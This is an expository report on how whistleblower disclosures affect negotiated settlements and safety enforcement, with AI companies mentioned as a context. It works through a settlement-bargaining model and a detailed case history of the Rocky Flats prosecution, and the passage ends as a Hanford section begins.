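# Insider disclosure and the enforcement of safety commitments at high-hazard sites and AI companies

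## Insider disclosures, settlements and how to compare them

An insider disclosure is information about a hazard, or about a breach of safety duties, that someone learns through their work and passes on. The person may be a reactor operator, a quality inspector in an aircraft factory or a researcher at an AI company, and may tell a manager, a government agency or a newspaper. Newspapers usually call such people whistleblowers. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person. Retaliation is any harm the employer does to the person for speaking, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay or shares.

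Governments enforce safety duties at dangerous enterprises largely through negotiation. When an agency finds a breach, the company agrees to a settlement that requires it to pay a penalty and make repairs. A common argument for insider disclosure is that it leads to heavier penalties and more repairs than negotiation would have produced without it. This is hard to establish because most disclosures also end in a settlement.

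### Why regulators depend on insiders

The operator of a complex plant knows more about it than any inspector does, because its staff wrote the procedures, ran the tests and saw the failures. An inspector comes for a few days and reads the records that the staff hand over. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, notes the same imbalance in lawsuits, where the defendant may know more than the plaintiff about whether a court would find him liable. A plaintiff can narrow the gap by interviewing witnesses or through discovery, in which a court compels each side to produce documents. But discovery comes only after somebody has sued, and an insider often provides the reason a regulator needs to open a case.

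Most of what outsiders learn about AI developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to release, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. The report cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) for openness to the public. The average score was 34 per cent on training data, 31 per cent on measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent on the effects of the models once in use. The index drew on reports that the developers themselves submitted, so even these figures rest partly on the companies' word. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many algorithms are proprietary and therefore hard to examine through legal discovery or public scrutiny. She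 proposes whistleblowing as a counterweight to this secrecy.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some evidence on who comes forward, drawn from cases between 1978 and 2020 across 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90 per cent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In 80 per cent of cases it was still going on, and where the end date is known it had typically lasted about three years, a long time for inspectors to have missed it or failed to stop it. Beri and Baker sampled at random, but from published lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample contains famous people whose reports succeeded. They also cite a less selective figure of 62 per cent insiders from the US Securities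 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays for tips about financial misconduct.

### Where a disclosure can go

Someone who finds a hazard can tell people inside the organisation, tell an authority, or tell the public.

Insiders can report a safety problem internally to a manager, the board or an employee concerns programme, which is an office outside the normal chain of command that handles such reports. Internal reporting can bring the fastest repair because the people who receive the report control the equipment. But they can also do nothing, and then nobody outside the organisation will know about the problem.

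An authority may be a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislative committee. A regulator can send inspectors. If they find a danger, it may be able to issue a stop-work order, which halts the activity until the operator fixes the fault, or impose a civil penalty, a fine that requires no criminal conviction. It can also refer the matter to prosecutors. In the United States, an insider who knows that a contractor has cheated the government can also bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. In such a suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of the recovery, which Beri and Baker put at 15 to 25 per cent.

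Staffing and the law both limit what an authority can do with a disclosure. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. Cases take years, so those awards were not for that year's tips, but the proportion gives an idea of how much sifting the staff must do. As for the law, Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer could release a model in breach of its own published safety policy without violating any existing statute. An inspector who hears of the breach may have nothing to enforce. Whether the employee who disclosed it has any protection then depends on how broad a range of subjects the whistleblower law covers, and the newer statutes for AI employees differ on this.

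Going public reaches voters, investors and legislators, but it gives the discloser no power to order anything. It is the channel most likely to lead to new law where existing law has a gap, and it also carries the most legal risk. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his non-disclosure agreements when he told the press how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. A series of federal inquiries followed.

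People tend to use these channels in sequence. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent of the final reports went to outsiders. Many of the people who went to a regulator or a reporter had therefore already raised the problem internally. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, most often by harassment or unjust dismissal. Retaliation can also discourage other employees who see it from speaking up, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

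### Kinds of settlement and who can enforce them

Broadly defined, a negotiated settlement is any agreement that ends an enforcement matter. Five kinds recur in the cases that follow, and they differ mainly in who can act if the company breaks the agreement.

| Settlement | What the parties agree | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance agreement | A contract between regulator and operator that sets dates for coming into line with the law | The regulator, through penalties written into the contract or by going to court |
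| Consent decree | A settlement that a judge enters as a court order | The court, which can punish a breach as contempt |
| Plea agreement | The defendant admits stated crimes in return for an agreed penalty or fewer charges | The court, which can reject the deal and which imposes the sentence; prosecutors can seek release from their promises if the defendant breaks the deal |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps stated promises | Prosecutors, by pressing the charges already on file |
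| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors do not pursue charges as long as the company keeps stated promises | Prosecutors, by bringing charges |

Judges have very little to do in the last two. The fullest official account of them is *Corporate Crime* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. It covered 152 agreements made between 1993 and September 2009. Twelve judges who had handled deferred prosecutions reported that they were generally not involved, and non-prosecution agreements typically never reach a court. The Manhattan Institute's *Justice Out of the Shadows* describes the two kinds of agreement as different in form rather than substance, and adds that a federal appeals court has accepted the Justice Department's narrow view of what judges may review. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, is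 harsher, complaining of deals that lawyers make in private, after which prosecutors usually drop any charges within two or three years.

An agreement may provide for an independent monitor, instead of a judge, to check that the company does what it promised. The company pays the monitor. In the 46 agreements where GAO found that a monitor had taken up the post, companies had hired 42 different people, 23 of whom had once worked for the Justice Department. Some companies valued that experience, but others worried about impartiality. In 2009, the Department had no measure of whether these arrangements reformed companies. GAO suggested tracking whether companies offended again and whether they carried out the terms of their agreements, and the Department agreed to develop measures.

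Such agreements are most common with the kind of company that runs large hazardous operations. Between the 2004 and 2009 financial years, local US attorneys brought 1,659 corporate prosecutions and made 94 agreements. The Criminal Division in Washington brought 38 prosecutions and made 44 agreements. Its officials explained that they deal more often with multinationals, many of which hold federal contracts they could lose if prosecuted.

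### Four outcomes to keep apart

A settlement can be harsh in one respect and mild in another, so the case histories in later sections record four outcomes separately.

Fines, restitution to victims and forfeited profits are the easiest outcomes to find and compare. Personal liability means that named managers are themselves charged or penalized. It can reduce what the company pays, since under the Justice Department guidance that GAO reviewed, adequate prosecution of the individuals responsible is a reason for leniency toward the company.

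Remediation means fixing the hazard or the practices that caused it. A company can pay a fine and still leave a tank leaking or its practices unchanged. Remediation takes the longest of the four to assess, so a settlement that looks strong when signed may look weak ten years later.

Settlements can also limit what the public learns. A trial puts evidence on the record, while a settlement may disclose only what the two sides chose to write down, or nothing. When the House Judiciary Committee asked for every deferred and non-prosecution agreement made since January 2003, the Justice Department sent 76. GAO later counted 99 for the same period. The Department had no central list, so even Congress could not have known about some of these agreements.

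### A simple model of the bargain

Economists' standard model of settlements shows how an insider's evidence can affect the amount a company pays. Suppose a company faces a penalty *F* if convicted, the probability of conviction is *p*, and a trial costs each side *c*. Prosecutors can expect *pF* from a trial but must spend *c*, so they will refuse any offer below *pF* − *c*. The company expects to lose *pF* and spend *c* at trial, so it will pay up to *pF* + *c* to settle. Any settlement falls between those two figures. In an example from Shavell, both sides expect a judgment of $50,000 and face trial costs of $10,000 each, so the settlement range is $40,000 to $60,000.

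Suppose *F* is $100 million and *c* is $5 million. With thin evidence, say *p* = 0.2, the range is $15 million to $25 million. If an insider then supplies documents that raise *p* to 0.6, the range becomes $55 million to $65 million. Both ends rise by $40 million, so the lowest settlement with the documents is more than twice the highest one without them. The width of the range stays the same because it is the sum of the two trial costs.

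That calculation assumes that both sides hold the same view of *p*. When they differ, a settlement is possible only if the prosecutors' estimate of the expected penalty exceeds the company's by no more than the two sides' combined trial costs. Here those costs are $10 million, so the prosecutors can be at most ten percentage points more confident than the company. If the prosecutors have the documents and the company doesn't know it, they will want at least $55 million, the company will offer at most $25 million, and the case will go to trial unless the prosecutors reveal what they have. On Shavell's account, trials happen when one side is more confident than the other thinks is justified, so confidence alone is not enough to cause one.

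At a hazardous site, the regulator may well be the less informed side. Suppose the company knows that the documents exist and expects them to come out at trial, so it puts *p* at 0.6, while the regulator, which has never heard of them, puts it at 0.2. The regulator would accept $15 million and the company would pay up to $65 million, so a deal is easy to reach, and a company that keeps quiet has a very good chance of settling near $15 million. An insider who comes forward raises the regulator's minimum from $15 million to $55 million and leaves the company's maximum unchanged. The disclosure is worth at least $40 million to the regulator if it would otherwise have settled at its minimum, and roughly nothing if it would somehow have held out for $60 million anyway.

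Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, presents an older, criminal version of the model, in which prosecutor and defendant bargain over a sentence instead of a sum of money. He finds that a lower probability of conviction, which depends partly on whether witnesses are available, generally leads to a lighter negotiated sentence. Prosecutors in the model also make concessions to avoid a trial, because they can use the resources they save to win convictions in other cases. This incentive is consistent with how most cases ended in the federal courts in 1967, when 73 per cent of defendants pleaded guilty and 13 per cent went to trial.

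Some of what the model leaves out matters more for safety than what it includes. It holds *F* fixed, although documents that prove managers knew of a danger may raise the penalty as well as the chance of conviction. At *F* = $150 million and *p* = 0.6, the range would be $85 million to $95 million. The model also omits remediation, although real parties trade money against repairs. A $20 million settlement with a firm timetable and a competent monitor could easily protect more people than a $60 million one with neither.

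Publicity is also missing, and it could raise or lower the most a company would pay to settle. A company that fears an open trial will pay more to avoid one, but it has less reason to do so once an insider has given the story to the newspapers. Political pressure can likewise make prosecution more likely after a scandal, or less likely when a plant employs much of a town.

Finally, the model assumes that the regulator wants only the largest expected penalty. Agencies have other interests and constraints. One may be short of staff, may have approved the design in question, or may own the site. Landes allowed for prosecutors who want the notoriety of a trial and therefore demand more to settle. *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (Bibas, 2004) calls the basic model oversimplified and lists what skews real bargains, including lawyers' pay and workloads, gaps in information, and agents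 whose interests differ from those of the people they represent. On Shavell's analysis, a plaintiff weighs his own gain and ignores his suit's deterrent effect on everyone else. A regulator should take that effect into account, but may not if it measures its performance by the number of cases it closes.

### Disclosure and settlement as stages of one process

US prosecutors now have written rules for how an insider's report affects a settlement. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers nearly all corporate criminal matters, according to the National Law Review. The policy rewards companies that report their own misconduct, but ordinarily they must do so before the Department learns of it and before any imminent threat of exposure. *DOJ Announces Self-Disclosure Policy for All Criminal Cases*, a client note from the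 law firm Davis Polk, describes an exception that lets a company still receive a declination, meaning a decision not to prosecute, after a whistleblower has reported to the company or the Department. The company must report the conduct as soon as reasonably practicable, no later than 120 days after receiving the whistleblower's report, and meet the policy's other conditions.

The Department will still offer a non-prosecution agreement to a company that reports in good faith but misses the test for voluntary disclosure, or that has aggravating factors against it, unless those factors are particularly egregious or numerous. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* sets out the terms: the agreement lasts under three years, requires no independent monitor to check the repairs, and carries a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the low end of the sentencing range.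 In the worked example, where the low end is $100 million, the fine would be $25 million to $50 million. That is at or above the most the company would have paid when the evidence was weak, but below the $55 million to $65 million that the simple model gives once the documents are disclosed. The insider has raised *p*, but has also cut *F* by prompting the company to report itself.

Asking whether disclosure is better than settlement therefore compares an early stage of a case with its last one. The fair comparison is between the settlement the parties reached with insider evidence and the one they would have reached without it, but nobody can observe both. For a single case, the nearest substitutes are any recorded offers from before the evidence arrived and the terms of earlier settlements with the same operator. Across many cases, researchers can compare enforcement actions with and without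 a whistleblower, which is how they have tested the model's prediction. A weakness of both methods is that insiders may come forward more readily about serious wrongdoing, which would have drawn heavier penalties anyway.

An insider may also come forward after the parties have signed an agreement. The question is then whether the company has kept its promises, and the type of agreement determines who can act on the disclosure. Under a consent decree, the insider's evidence can go before a judge, who can punish a breach. Under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, the evidence goes to the prosecutors who negotiated the deal, and they decide whether the company has broken it.

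## Rocky Flats: an FBI raid that ended in a plea bargain

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles northwest of Denver, made the plutonium triggers for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned it, and Rockwell International ran it under contract from 1975 until the end of 1989. The day after federal agents raided the plant, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that about 6,000 people worked there.

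In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Several insiders had given investigators information by then, but the records are only weak evidence that disclosure achieved more than negotiation. The FBI had probably opened its inquiry before the best-known insider came forward, regulators already knew about much of what Rockwell later admitted, and prosecutors negotiated the penalty.

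### The compliance agreement of 1986

The largest part of Rockwell's pay was a bonus that the Department awarded twice a year. According to the Supreme Court's *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States* (2007), the size of the bonus depended on the Department's ratings of the company in several areas, including environment, safety and health. But Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which investigated the plant, found that between 1985 and 1989 Department managers left environmental compliance out of the bonus criteria, so that Rockwell could most easily earn the money by concentrating on weapons production.

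The jurors' report needs to be read with caution. They wrote it without the prosecutors' help, and according to *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* (Hassler, 1994), the judge who received it found that it dealt in "rumor and conjecture" and made charges that the evidence did not support. But the jurors had heard more than two years of testimony, and they describe the plant's dealings with its regulators in detail.

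Most of those dealings concerned the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which since November 1980 has required a permit to store, treat or dispose of hazardous waste. In 1983 the Department's general counsel claimed that the Act did not apply to its weapons plants at all. A federal judge in Tennessee rejected that view the next year, in a case about another plant. The Department then argued that it alone could regulate waste containing anything radioactive. Rocky Flats held a lot of this "mixed" waste.

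In July 1986, after seven months of negotiation, the Department signed a compliance agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Colorado Department of Health. The Department accepted the two regulators' oversight of hazardous waste and of mixed waste with low levels of radioactivity, but kept control of mixed waste more heavily contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. According to the jurors, the Department consistently refused to sign any agreement that set fines for continuing violations. None of the plant's agreements set a deadline for complying with the Act, and a federal judge called the name "compliance agreement" a misnomer.

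The EPA could not make up for these gaps by suing the Department. Its regional supervisor for hazardous waste told the jurors that the agency would not have let a private company break the law so badly or for so long. Inspectors also had trouble getting in, because the Department turned down nearly all requests from both regulators, citing national security or lack of jurisdiction. The Department's own oversight was thin. When a new Department manager arrived in November 1985, two of its roughly 55 staff at the site worked on environment and safety, both part-time.

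### What insiders supplied and what the agents found

Jim Stone was an engineer at Rocky Flats from November 1980 until Rockwell laid him off in March 1986. In June 1987 he went to the FBI with 2,300 pages of documents. He alleged that the plant took in hazardous and nuclear waste from other sites without the public's knowledge, and that Rockwell forbade its employees to discuss controversies in front of Department staff. He also said that a pilot incinerator had burned waste daily since 1981, and that waste lagoons tended to overflow after heavy rain.

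The jurors wrote that the FBI had opened its investigation a month earlier, in May 1987, prompted by a permit application that Rockwell and the Department had filed with the state. They also wrote that the FBI relied mainly on state files to justify its search warrant. Government lawyers later gave Stone a larger role. In *Rockwell Int'l Corp. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, Clement, Keisler and colleagues wrote that an agent obtained the warrant on the basis of Stone's information. But they had a reason to stress his contribution, because they were defending his right to share in a judgment against Rockwell. The Court wrote that the warrant rested "in part" on what he was said to have told the agents, which is consistent with the jurors' chronology.

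Jacqueline Brever, who worked in plutonium recovery, kept a journal of practices that departed from the manuals. In *Nuclear whistleblower*, she describes how staff shut the valves on tank gauges when inspectors came, so that the tanks appeared empty. In 1987 she typed up part of the journal and filed a safety complaint. She writes that Rockwell treated it as a sexual harassment complaint and concluded that she had made it up.

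She later testified that managers had threatened her after she began talking to the FBI about possibly illegal burning in the plant's Building 771, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats*. By her account, the plant's third-ranking manager made the threat a week after the raid, saying that whistleblowers would be "dealt with severely and completely". The timing suggests that she helped build the case after the raid rather than prompting the raid itself.

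Some of the most damaging inside evidence came from the Energy Department's own findings. Jon Lipsky, the FBI agent who led the investigation, cited them in his 116-page affidavit for the warrant, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows*. In May 1987 the Department had paid Rockwell a bonus of $8.6 million and rated it highly for safety and waste handling. But around the same time, the Department also found that Rockwell had significant problems controlling radioactive contamination and had supplied erroneous and incomplete reports. Lipsky also alleged that Rockwell and Department officials had falsely certified the groundwater monitoring in November 1985, knowing it fell short of the law.

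The agents also gathered their own evidence. In October 1988, Lipsky and an EPA colleague told Mike Norton, the US attorney in Denver, that they wanted to raid the plant, according to Calhoun in *Wake-up Call*. Norton let them continue investigating and arrange aerial surveillance. On three nights that December, aircraft took infrared images of Building 771, which the Department had closed over a safety violation. The agents concluded that Rockwell was secretly running the incinerator inside.

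This "midnight burning" became the best-known allegation in the case, but prosecutors decided after years of investigation that it had not happened. Lipsky still believed it had, but Hassler interviewed the other principal members of the prosecution team, including the lead EPA agent, and none agreed with Lipsky. The prosecutors did find that Rockwell had used the incinerator to treat hazardous waste at other times, and the jurors concluded that Rockwell had no permit to do so.

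Regulators already knew about much of the conduct that Rockwell eventually admitted. Workers mixed toxic sludge from the plant's evaporation ponds with cement and poured the mixture, called pondcrete, into large boxes to harden into blocks. In May 1988 several blocks leaked outdoors, and the Department discovered thousands more that had never set. That summer the EPA learned that Rockwell was spraying wastewater over a leaking waste dump. In February 1989 chromic acid spilled into the sewage plant. Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water onto frozen fields, and some of it ran off into local creeks. Rockwell reported the spill to the EPA and the state six days late.

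Workers added evidence that managers knew what they were doing, which some of the charges depended on. One chemical operator testified that he had regularly warned his foreman about leaking pondcrete, and that the foreman told him to cap the soft blocks with concrete to fool inspectors. John Krupar, a Department inspector, said the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the blocks after he reported them. But few employees cooperated, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, and this was one reason prosecutors felt unable to prove the most serious allegations.

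### The raid and the grand jury

*Fifty for 150* (Young, 2026) recounts that Lipsky arrived on 6 June 1989 for what the plant's staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. He had a search warrant and 75 FBI and EPA agents with him. The FBI had never raided another federal agency before, according to the magazine 5280. Agents took 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from the Department's office in Albuquerque, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. They made no arrests and did not shut down any part of the plant. The next day the Colorado Department of Health announced finding 25 environmental violations there.

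That autumn Rockwell's director of environmental affairs warned its chairman that operating the plant at all would expose the company to prosecution. The law made it a crime to produce mixed waste that had no permitted site for permanent storage, and the United States had no such site. Rockwell gave up the contract at the end of December, and another contractor, EG&G, took over. Secretary of Energy James Watkins permanently ended weapons production at Rocky Flats in January 1992.

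Special Grand Jury 89-2, made up of 23 Colorado citizens, first met in August 1989. A grand jury decides whether to charge someone with a crime, and it works in secret with no defence lawyer or judge in the room. Over the next two years Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, presented 110 witnesses and more than 2,000 exhibits. By August 1991 the jurors wanted to indict Rockwell, EG&G, five Rockwell managers and three Department managers, and to publish a report on the regulators' failures. They did not know that the prosecutors had been negotiating a plea with Rockwell for nine months.

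Rockwell's lawyers asked that the grand jury not issue a report. The prosecutors in Denver wanted one, but senior officials at the Justice Department in Washington ruled in November 1991 that the law allowed such reports only on organised crime. Norton and Fimberg then told the jurors about the settlement, which charged no individuals, and Norton refused to sign any indictments. The jurors carried on without them and used the computer of one member, a lawyer, to write their own report. In March 1992 the prosecutors asked the jurors to endorse the government's account of the case instead, but they voted 8 to 7 against doing so.

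### The plea agreement

Prosecutors filed the charges themselves, and on 26 March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under the hazardous-waste Act and the Clean Water Act. The counts covered the pondcrete, the chromic acid spill, the spraying and several other cases of illegal storage or discharge. Rockwell was fined $18.5 million, of which $16.5 million went to the federal government and $2 million to Colorado. The fine was four times the previous record for a hazardous-waste case. Only Exxon's for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had been a larger criminal penalty under any environmental law. The prosecutors pointed out that this was the first time an Energy Department contractor would pay its own fine instead of passing it on to the taxpayer.

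Hassler, who worked on the case at the Justice Department in 1990 and 1991, describes what each of the four lawyers handling it thought would be a fair settlement.

| Prosecutor | Proposed settlement |
|---|---|
| First Denver lawyer | $21 million to $28 million |
| First Washington lawyer | $6 million |
| Second Washington lawyer | $4 million |
| Second Denver lawyer | $1 million |

Four lawyers on the prosecution team gave valuations of the case that ranged from $1 million to at least $21 million, a wider gap than new evidence would usually explain. In the simple model of bargaining, by contrast, the prosecution has a single estimate of its chance of winning. Norton at first agreed to settle for $15.5 million, and Fimberg then helped raise the figure by $3 million.

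A House subcommittee chaired by Howard Wolpe noted that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell earned at the plant from 1987 to 1989, the years of the pollution. Those earnings therefore came to about $22.5 million, and the fine equaled roughly four-fifths of three years' earnings from one contract. The May 1987 bonus alone would have covered almost half the fine.

The agreement also prevented other state and federal agencies from suing Rockwell, a concession the subcommittee thought could be worth millions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report*. The protection was incomplete, because the government later joined Stone's fraud suit.

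### Whether the deal was too lenient

The Wolpe subcommittee held closed hearings in September 1992 and reported in January 1993. It accused senior Justice Department officials of treating environmental crimes as unimportant and of adding to the pressure on prosecutors in Denver to accept a low fine. It also found that the prosecutors had settled in advance on a "bottom line" of no felony indictments against individuals, despite significant evidence of criminal acts by Rockwell officials.

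Hassler's figures undermine the first charge. The subcommittee had listed the lawyer who proposed $1 million as a Washington official, but he worked for Norton in Denver. After that correction, the most and least ambitious proposals both came from Denver, and the Washington lawyers' proposals fell in between. Norton testified that he could recall no major disagreement with Washington. Both men were defending work they had taken part in, but the mistake about the lawyer's office is easy to check, and correcting it removes the subcommittee's main evidence on the fine.

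The decision to charge no individuals is harder to defend. Norton maintained the plea covered the most serious crimes his office could readily prove, and that the office had given up no individual indictments. Fimberg was less definite. He later said that without the settlement the team "would have wrestled further" over charging individuals. He told the subcommittee that his team had expected to find rogue employees but instead found an institutional culture that neither Congress nor the regulators had challenged. He doubted it was fair to prosecute people for acting as everyone around them did. Wolpe replied that this came close to the Nuremberg defence, and that a culture is only individuals acting on certain values.

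The contractor's best argument was that it had done what its customer, the Energy Department, wanted. Rockwell and EG&G both maintained that nobody could run the plant without breaking some environmental law. The prosecutors accepted part of this argument. They wrote that they brought no charge over using the incinerator for hazardous waste because the Energy Department had "endorsed and directed" the practice.

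The argument that Rockwell was following the Department's instructions is much weaker for some of the other conduct. The jurors found that during the chromic acid spill, a Department employee asked Rockwell to stop spraying until somebody had identified the liquid, and Rockwell carried on. In the later fraud case, the government and Stone said that Rockwell knew by October 1986 that many pondcrete blocks were soft. The Department did not find out until May 1988, and Rockwell cannot easily claim to have been following its instructions about a problem that Rockwell kept from it.

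The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats* reported that the Justice Department published a defence of the case in 1994. The Department conceded that its lawyers had not handled the matter perfectly, but called the plea "an appropriate exercise of prosecutorial discretion" and denied any improper political or personal influence. Wolpe, who had left Congress by then, said this response was to be expected.

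The Department could cite Fimberg's office in support of its view of the evidence. The head of the Denver team was generally its most optimistic member, yet he told the subcommittee's staff that this had been an "extremely difficult, very problematic case". The hazardous-waste law was new, its application to weapons plants was disputed, and the Energy Department had approved some of the conduct. These problems were a good reason to settle, but they do not explain why no manager had to admit even a misdemeanour. One prosecutor pressed for managers to enter misdemeanour pleas but, according to the subcommittee, received little or no support from Washington or from Norton.

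### How much the public learned

The subcommittee's most serious complaint was that prosecutors had bargained away their right to tell the public what had happened at Rocky Flats. They did file a 128-page memorandum describing the case, which was more than many settlements produce. In it, they blamed a "prevailing DOE 'culture'" and described the Department as hostile to outside regulation.

But the people who wrote it had argued over how much to say. Peter Murtha, a Justice Department lawyer who wrote the first draft, warned his superiors that Fimberg's revisions were too harsh. He feared they would make people ask why nobody faced charges and whether $18 million was enough, and that this pressure might persuade the judge to reject the deal. Some of Fimberg's language stayed in the final version.

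The judge, Sherman Finesilver, approved the plea in June 1992 and sealed the jurors' report. A court order now kept evidence from the public, as national security secrecy had before. Within days of Finesilver announcing in September that the report was sealed, the Denver weekly *Westword* published extracts that one or more jurors had leaked. Twelve jurors later wrote to President-elect Clinton asking for a special prosecutor. The Justice Department responded by investigating the jurors for breaking grand jury secrecy.

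In January 1993 Finesilver released an edited version of the report with the prosecutors' replies. He left out the names of the eight people the jurors had wanted to indict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released*. The report gave the public a long account of how the Department and its regulators had tolerated violations, though it contained no sensational new crime. The jurors, whom the court had summoned to hear the evidence, risked punishment for contempt to make that disclosure.

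### Stone's suit and the Supreme Court

In July 1989, a month after the raid, Stone brought a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act. He claimed that Rockwell had concealed environmental, safety and health problems from the Energy Department to collect its bonuses. The government at first declined to take part, then joined the suit in the mid-1990s.

In 1999 the jury found against Rockwell for the three bonus periods between April 1987 and September 1988, all of which involved pondcrete. It set the damages at $1,390,775.80, which the Act triples to about $4.17 million. At the usual share of 15 to 25 per cent, Stone could have expected roughly $630,000 to $1 million.

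Rockwell argued that Stone was entitled to nothing. The Act barred private suits based on allegations that were already public, unless the person suing was an "original source" with direct and independent knowledge of the information behind the claim. By the time he sued, newspapers had covered the leaking pondcrete and the FBI's allegations.

In 1982 Stone reviewed the design for making pondcrete and wrote that it would not work. He thought the pipes would fail to remove the sludge properly and so spoil the mixture. But Rockwell made solid blocks for as long as Stone worked there, and soft ones were discovered only after he had left. At the trial, Stone's lawyer and the government's lawyer both blamed the soft blocks on a new foreman, who took over in the winter of 1986 and used too little cement in order to speed up production.

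In March 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against Stone by six votes to two. Justice Scalia wrote that Stone had predicted the failure without knowing of it, and that he had been wrong about the cause. A valid claim on another subject could not make this one valid, because a person must qualify separately for each claim. The ruling removed Stone from the case, but the government kept its right to recover the money.

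The trial record also shows that he contributed little to the pondcrete verdict. None of the witnesses he had named as having relevant knowledge testified, and neither side introduced the documents he had given the government when he sued. His 1982 memo was among the 2,300 pages he gave the FBI, but the trial court found that he had not shown that he ever discussed pondcrete with the agents. He had drawn attention to a badly run plant, but under the law he could be paid only for knowledge of the particular fraud the government proved.

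### The cleanup

Some grand jurors reportedly wanted the fine to match the cost of cleaning up Rocky Flats. The Energy Department estimated that cost at $1.3 billion, about 70 times what Rockwell paid. The public instead paid for much of the cleanup, under agreements between regulators and the Department.

The EPA and the Department signed the agreement on water pollution in March 1991, largely because of the chromic acid spill. According to *Case History of a Clean Water Act Compliance Agreement*, a paper from EG&G's Rocky Flats subsidiary, the agreement required plans to improve the sewage plant, protect surface water and study the effects of old sludge. The operator expected to finish the resulting projects in 1997 at a cost of more than $35 million, compared with Rockwell's $4 million fine for the water offences.

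The agreement on hazardous waste, signed two months later, was much weaker. The EPA's regional administrator refused to sign a draft that set no penalties for non-compliance, and the agency's deputy head in Washington took the decision away from him. The jurors wrote that the final agreement had no penalties and no deadline for obeying the law. EG&G, the new operator, still had nowhere lawful to put the plant's mixed waste, and in June 1992, three months after Rockwell's plea, Colorado cited it for 56 hazardous-waste violations.

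The contractor declared the cleanup complete in October 2005. A 1993 estimate had put it at 30 years and $1 billion. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup Of Rocky Flats* (2006) reports that the work was behind schedule and over budget in 2001, but the contractor then finished well ahead of schedule.

Whether the site is clean enough remains in dispute. Lipsky retired early from the FBI to oppose the government's plan to turn land there into a wildlife refuge. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent* covered a news conference at which he and other critics accused the government of playing down the contamination to save money and avoid alarming residents. In April 2015 the Energy Department's site manager told a local council that the refuge was safe for unlimited use, which Lipsky again disputed. His experience of the investigation gives his warning some weight, but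 he also held to the midnight-burning theory after his colleagues dropped it. Soil measurements would be better evidence than either man's assurance.

### Scoring the case

Before the raid, Rockwell's only reported penalty at the plant was $47,500, paid to the EPA for mishandling electrical transformers. This is the closest evidence of what ordinary enforcement would have produced without the raid.

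| Outcome | Result | Change from earlier enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $18.5 million fine, and a fraud judgment of about $4.17 million | Very large: the fine alone was nearly 400 times the earlier penalty |
| Personal liability | No individual charged | None |
| Remediation | Water repairs under a separate agreement; hazardous-waste violations continued after the plea; cleanup declared complete in 2005 | Large in the end, but only partly due to the prosecution |
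| Public knowledge | Prosecutors' memorandum, edited grand jury report and congressional inquiry | Large, thanks mainly to the jurors and Congress |

Insiders deserve only part of the credit for the increase in money. Stone helped the FBI obtain its warrant, and workers supplied evidence of what managers knew, but the state's files had already given the agents grounds for a criminal case. The bigger change was in who enforced the law. The EPA could not take the Energy Department to court and had settled for agreements without penalties, but a US attorney could prosecute the contractor.

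Norton was unusual in being willing to do so. Fimberg told the congressional investigators that Hanford and Savannah River, two of the Department's other plants, were even worse than Rocky Flats, and that he saw no federal prosecutors there taking them on.

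## Hanford: whistleblowers at a site governed by a cleanup agreement

The Hanford site in eastern Washington State produced plutonium for nuclear weapons from the Second World War until 1988. Day (2014), in *When the Whistle Didn’t Blow*, reports that the site covers 586 square miles and holds 56 million gallons of high-level radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks.

The site's regulators have relied mainly on an agreement they signed with the Energy Department in 1989 and have renegotiated several times since. Insiders disclosed serious problems before and after the signing, so Hanford allows a comparison of negotiation and disclosure at a single site. The comparison is imperfect because the agreement mainly concerns old waste, while the disclosures concerned how contractors built and ran plants.

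### The Tri-Party Agreement

On 15 May 1989 the Department of Energy, the EPA and the Washington State Department of Ecology signed the Hanford Federal Facility Agreement and Consent Order, usually called the Tri-Party Agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Tri-Party Agreement*, it applies two federal laws to the site, the Superfund law on cleaning up contaminated land and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which covers hazardous waste. The Department had resisted the second law at Rocky Flats. The agreement ranks the cleanup tasks, assigns responsibility for them, gives the Department a basis for its budget requests and sets milestones, which are tasks with deadlines that the regulators can enforce.

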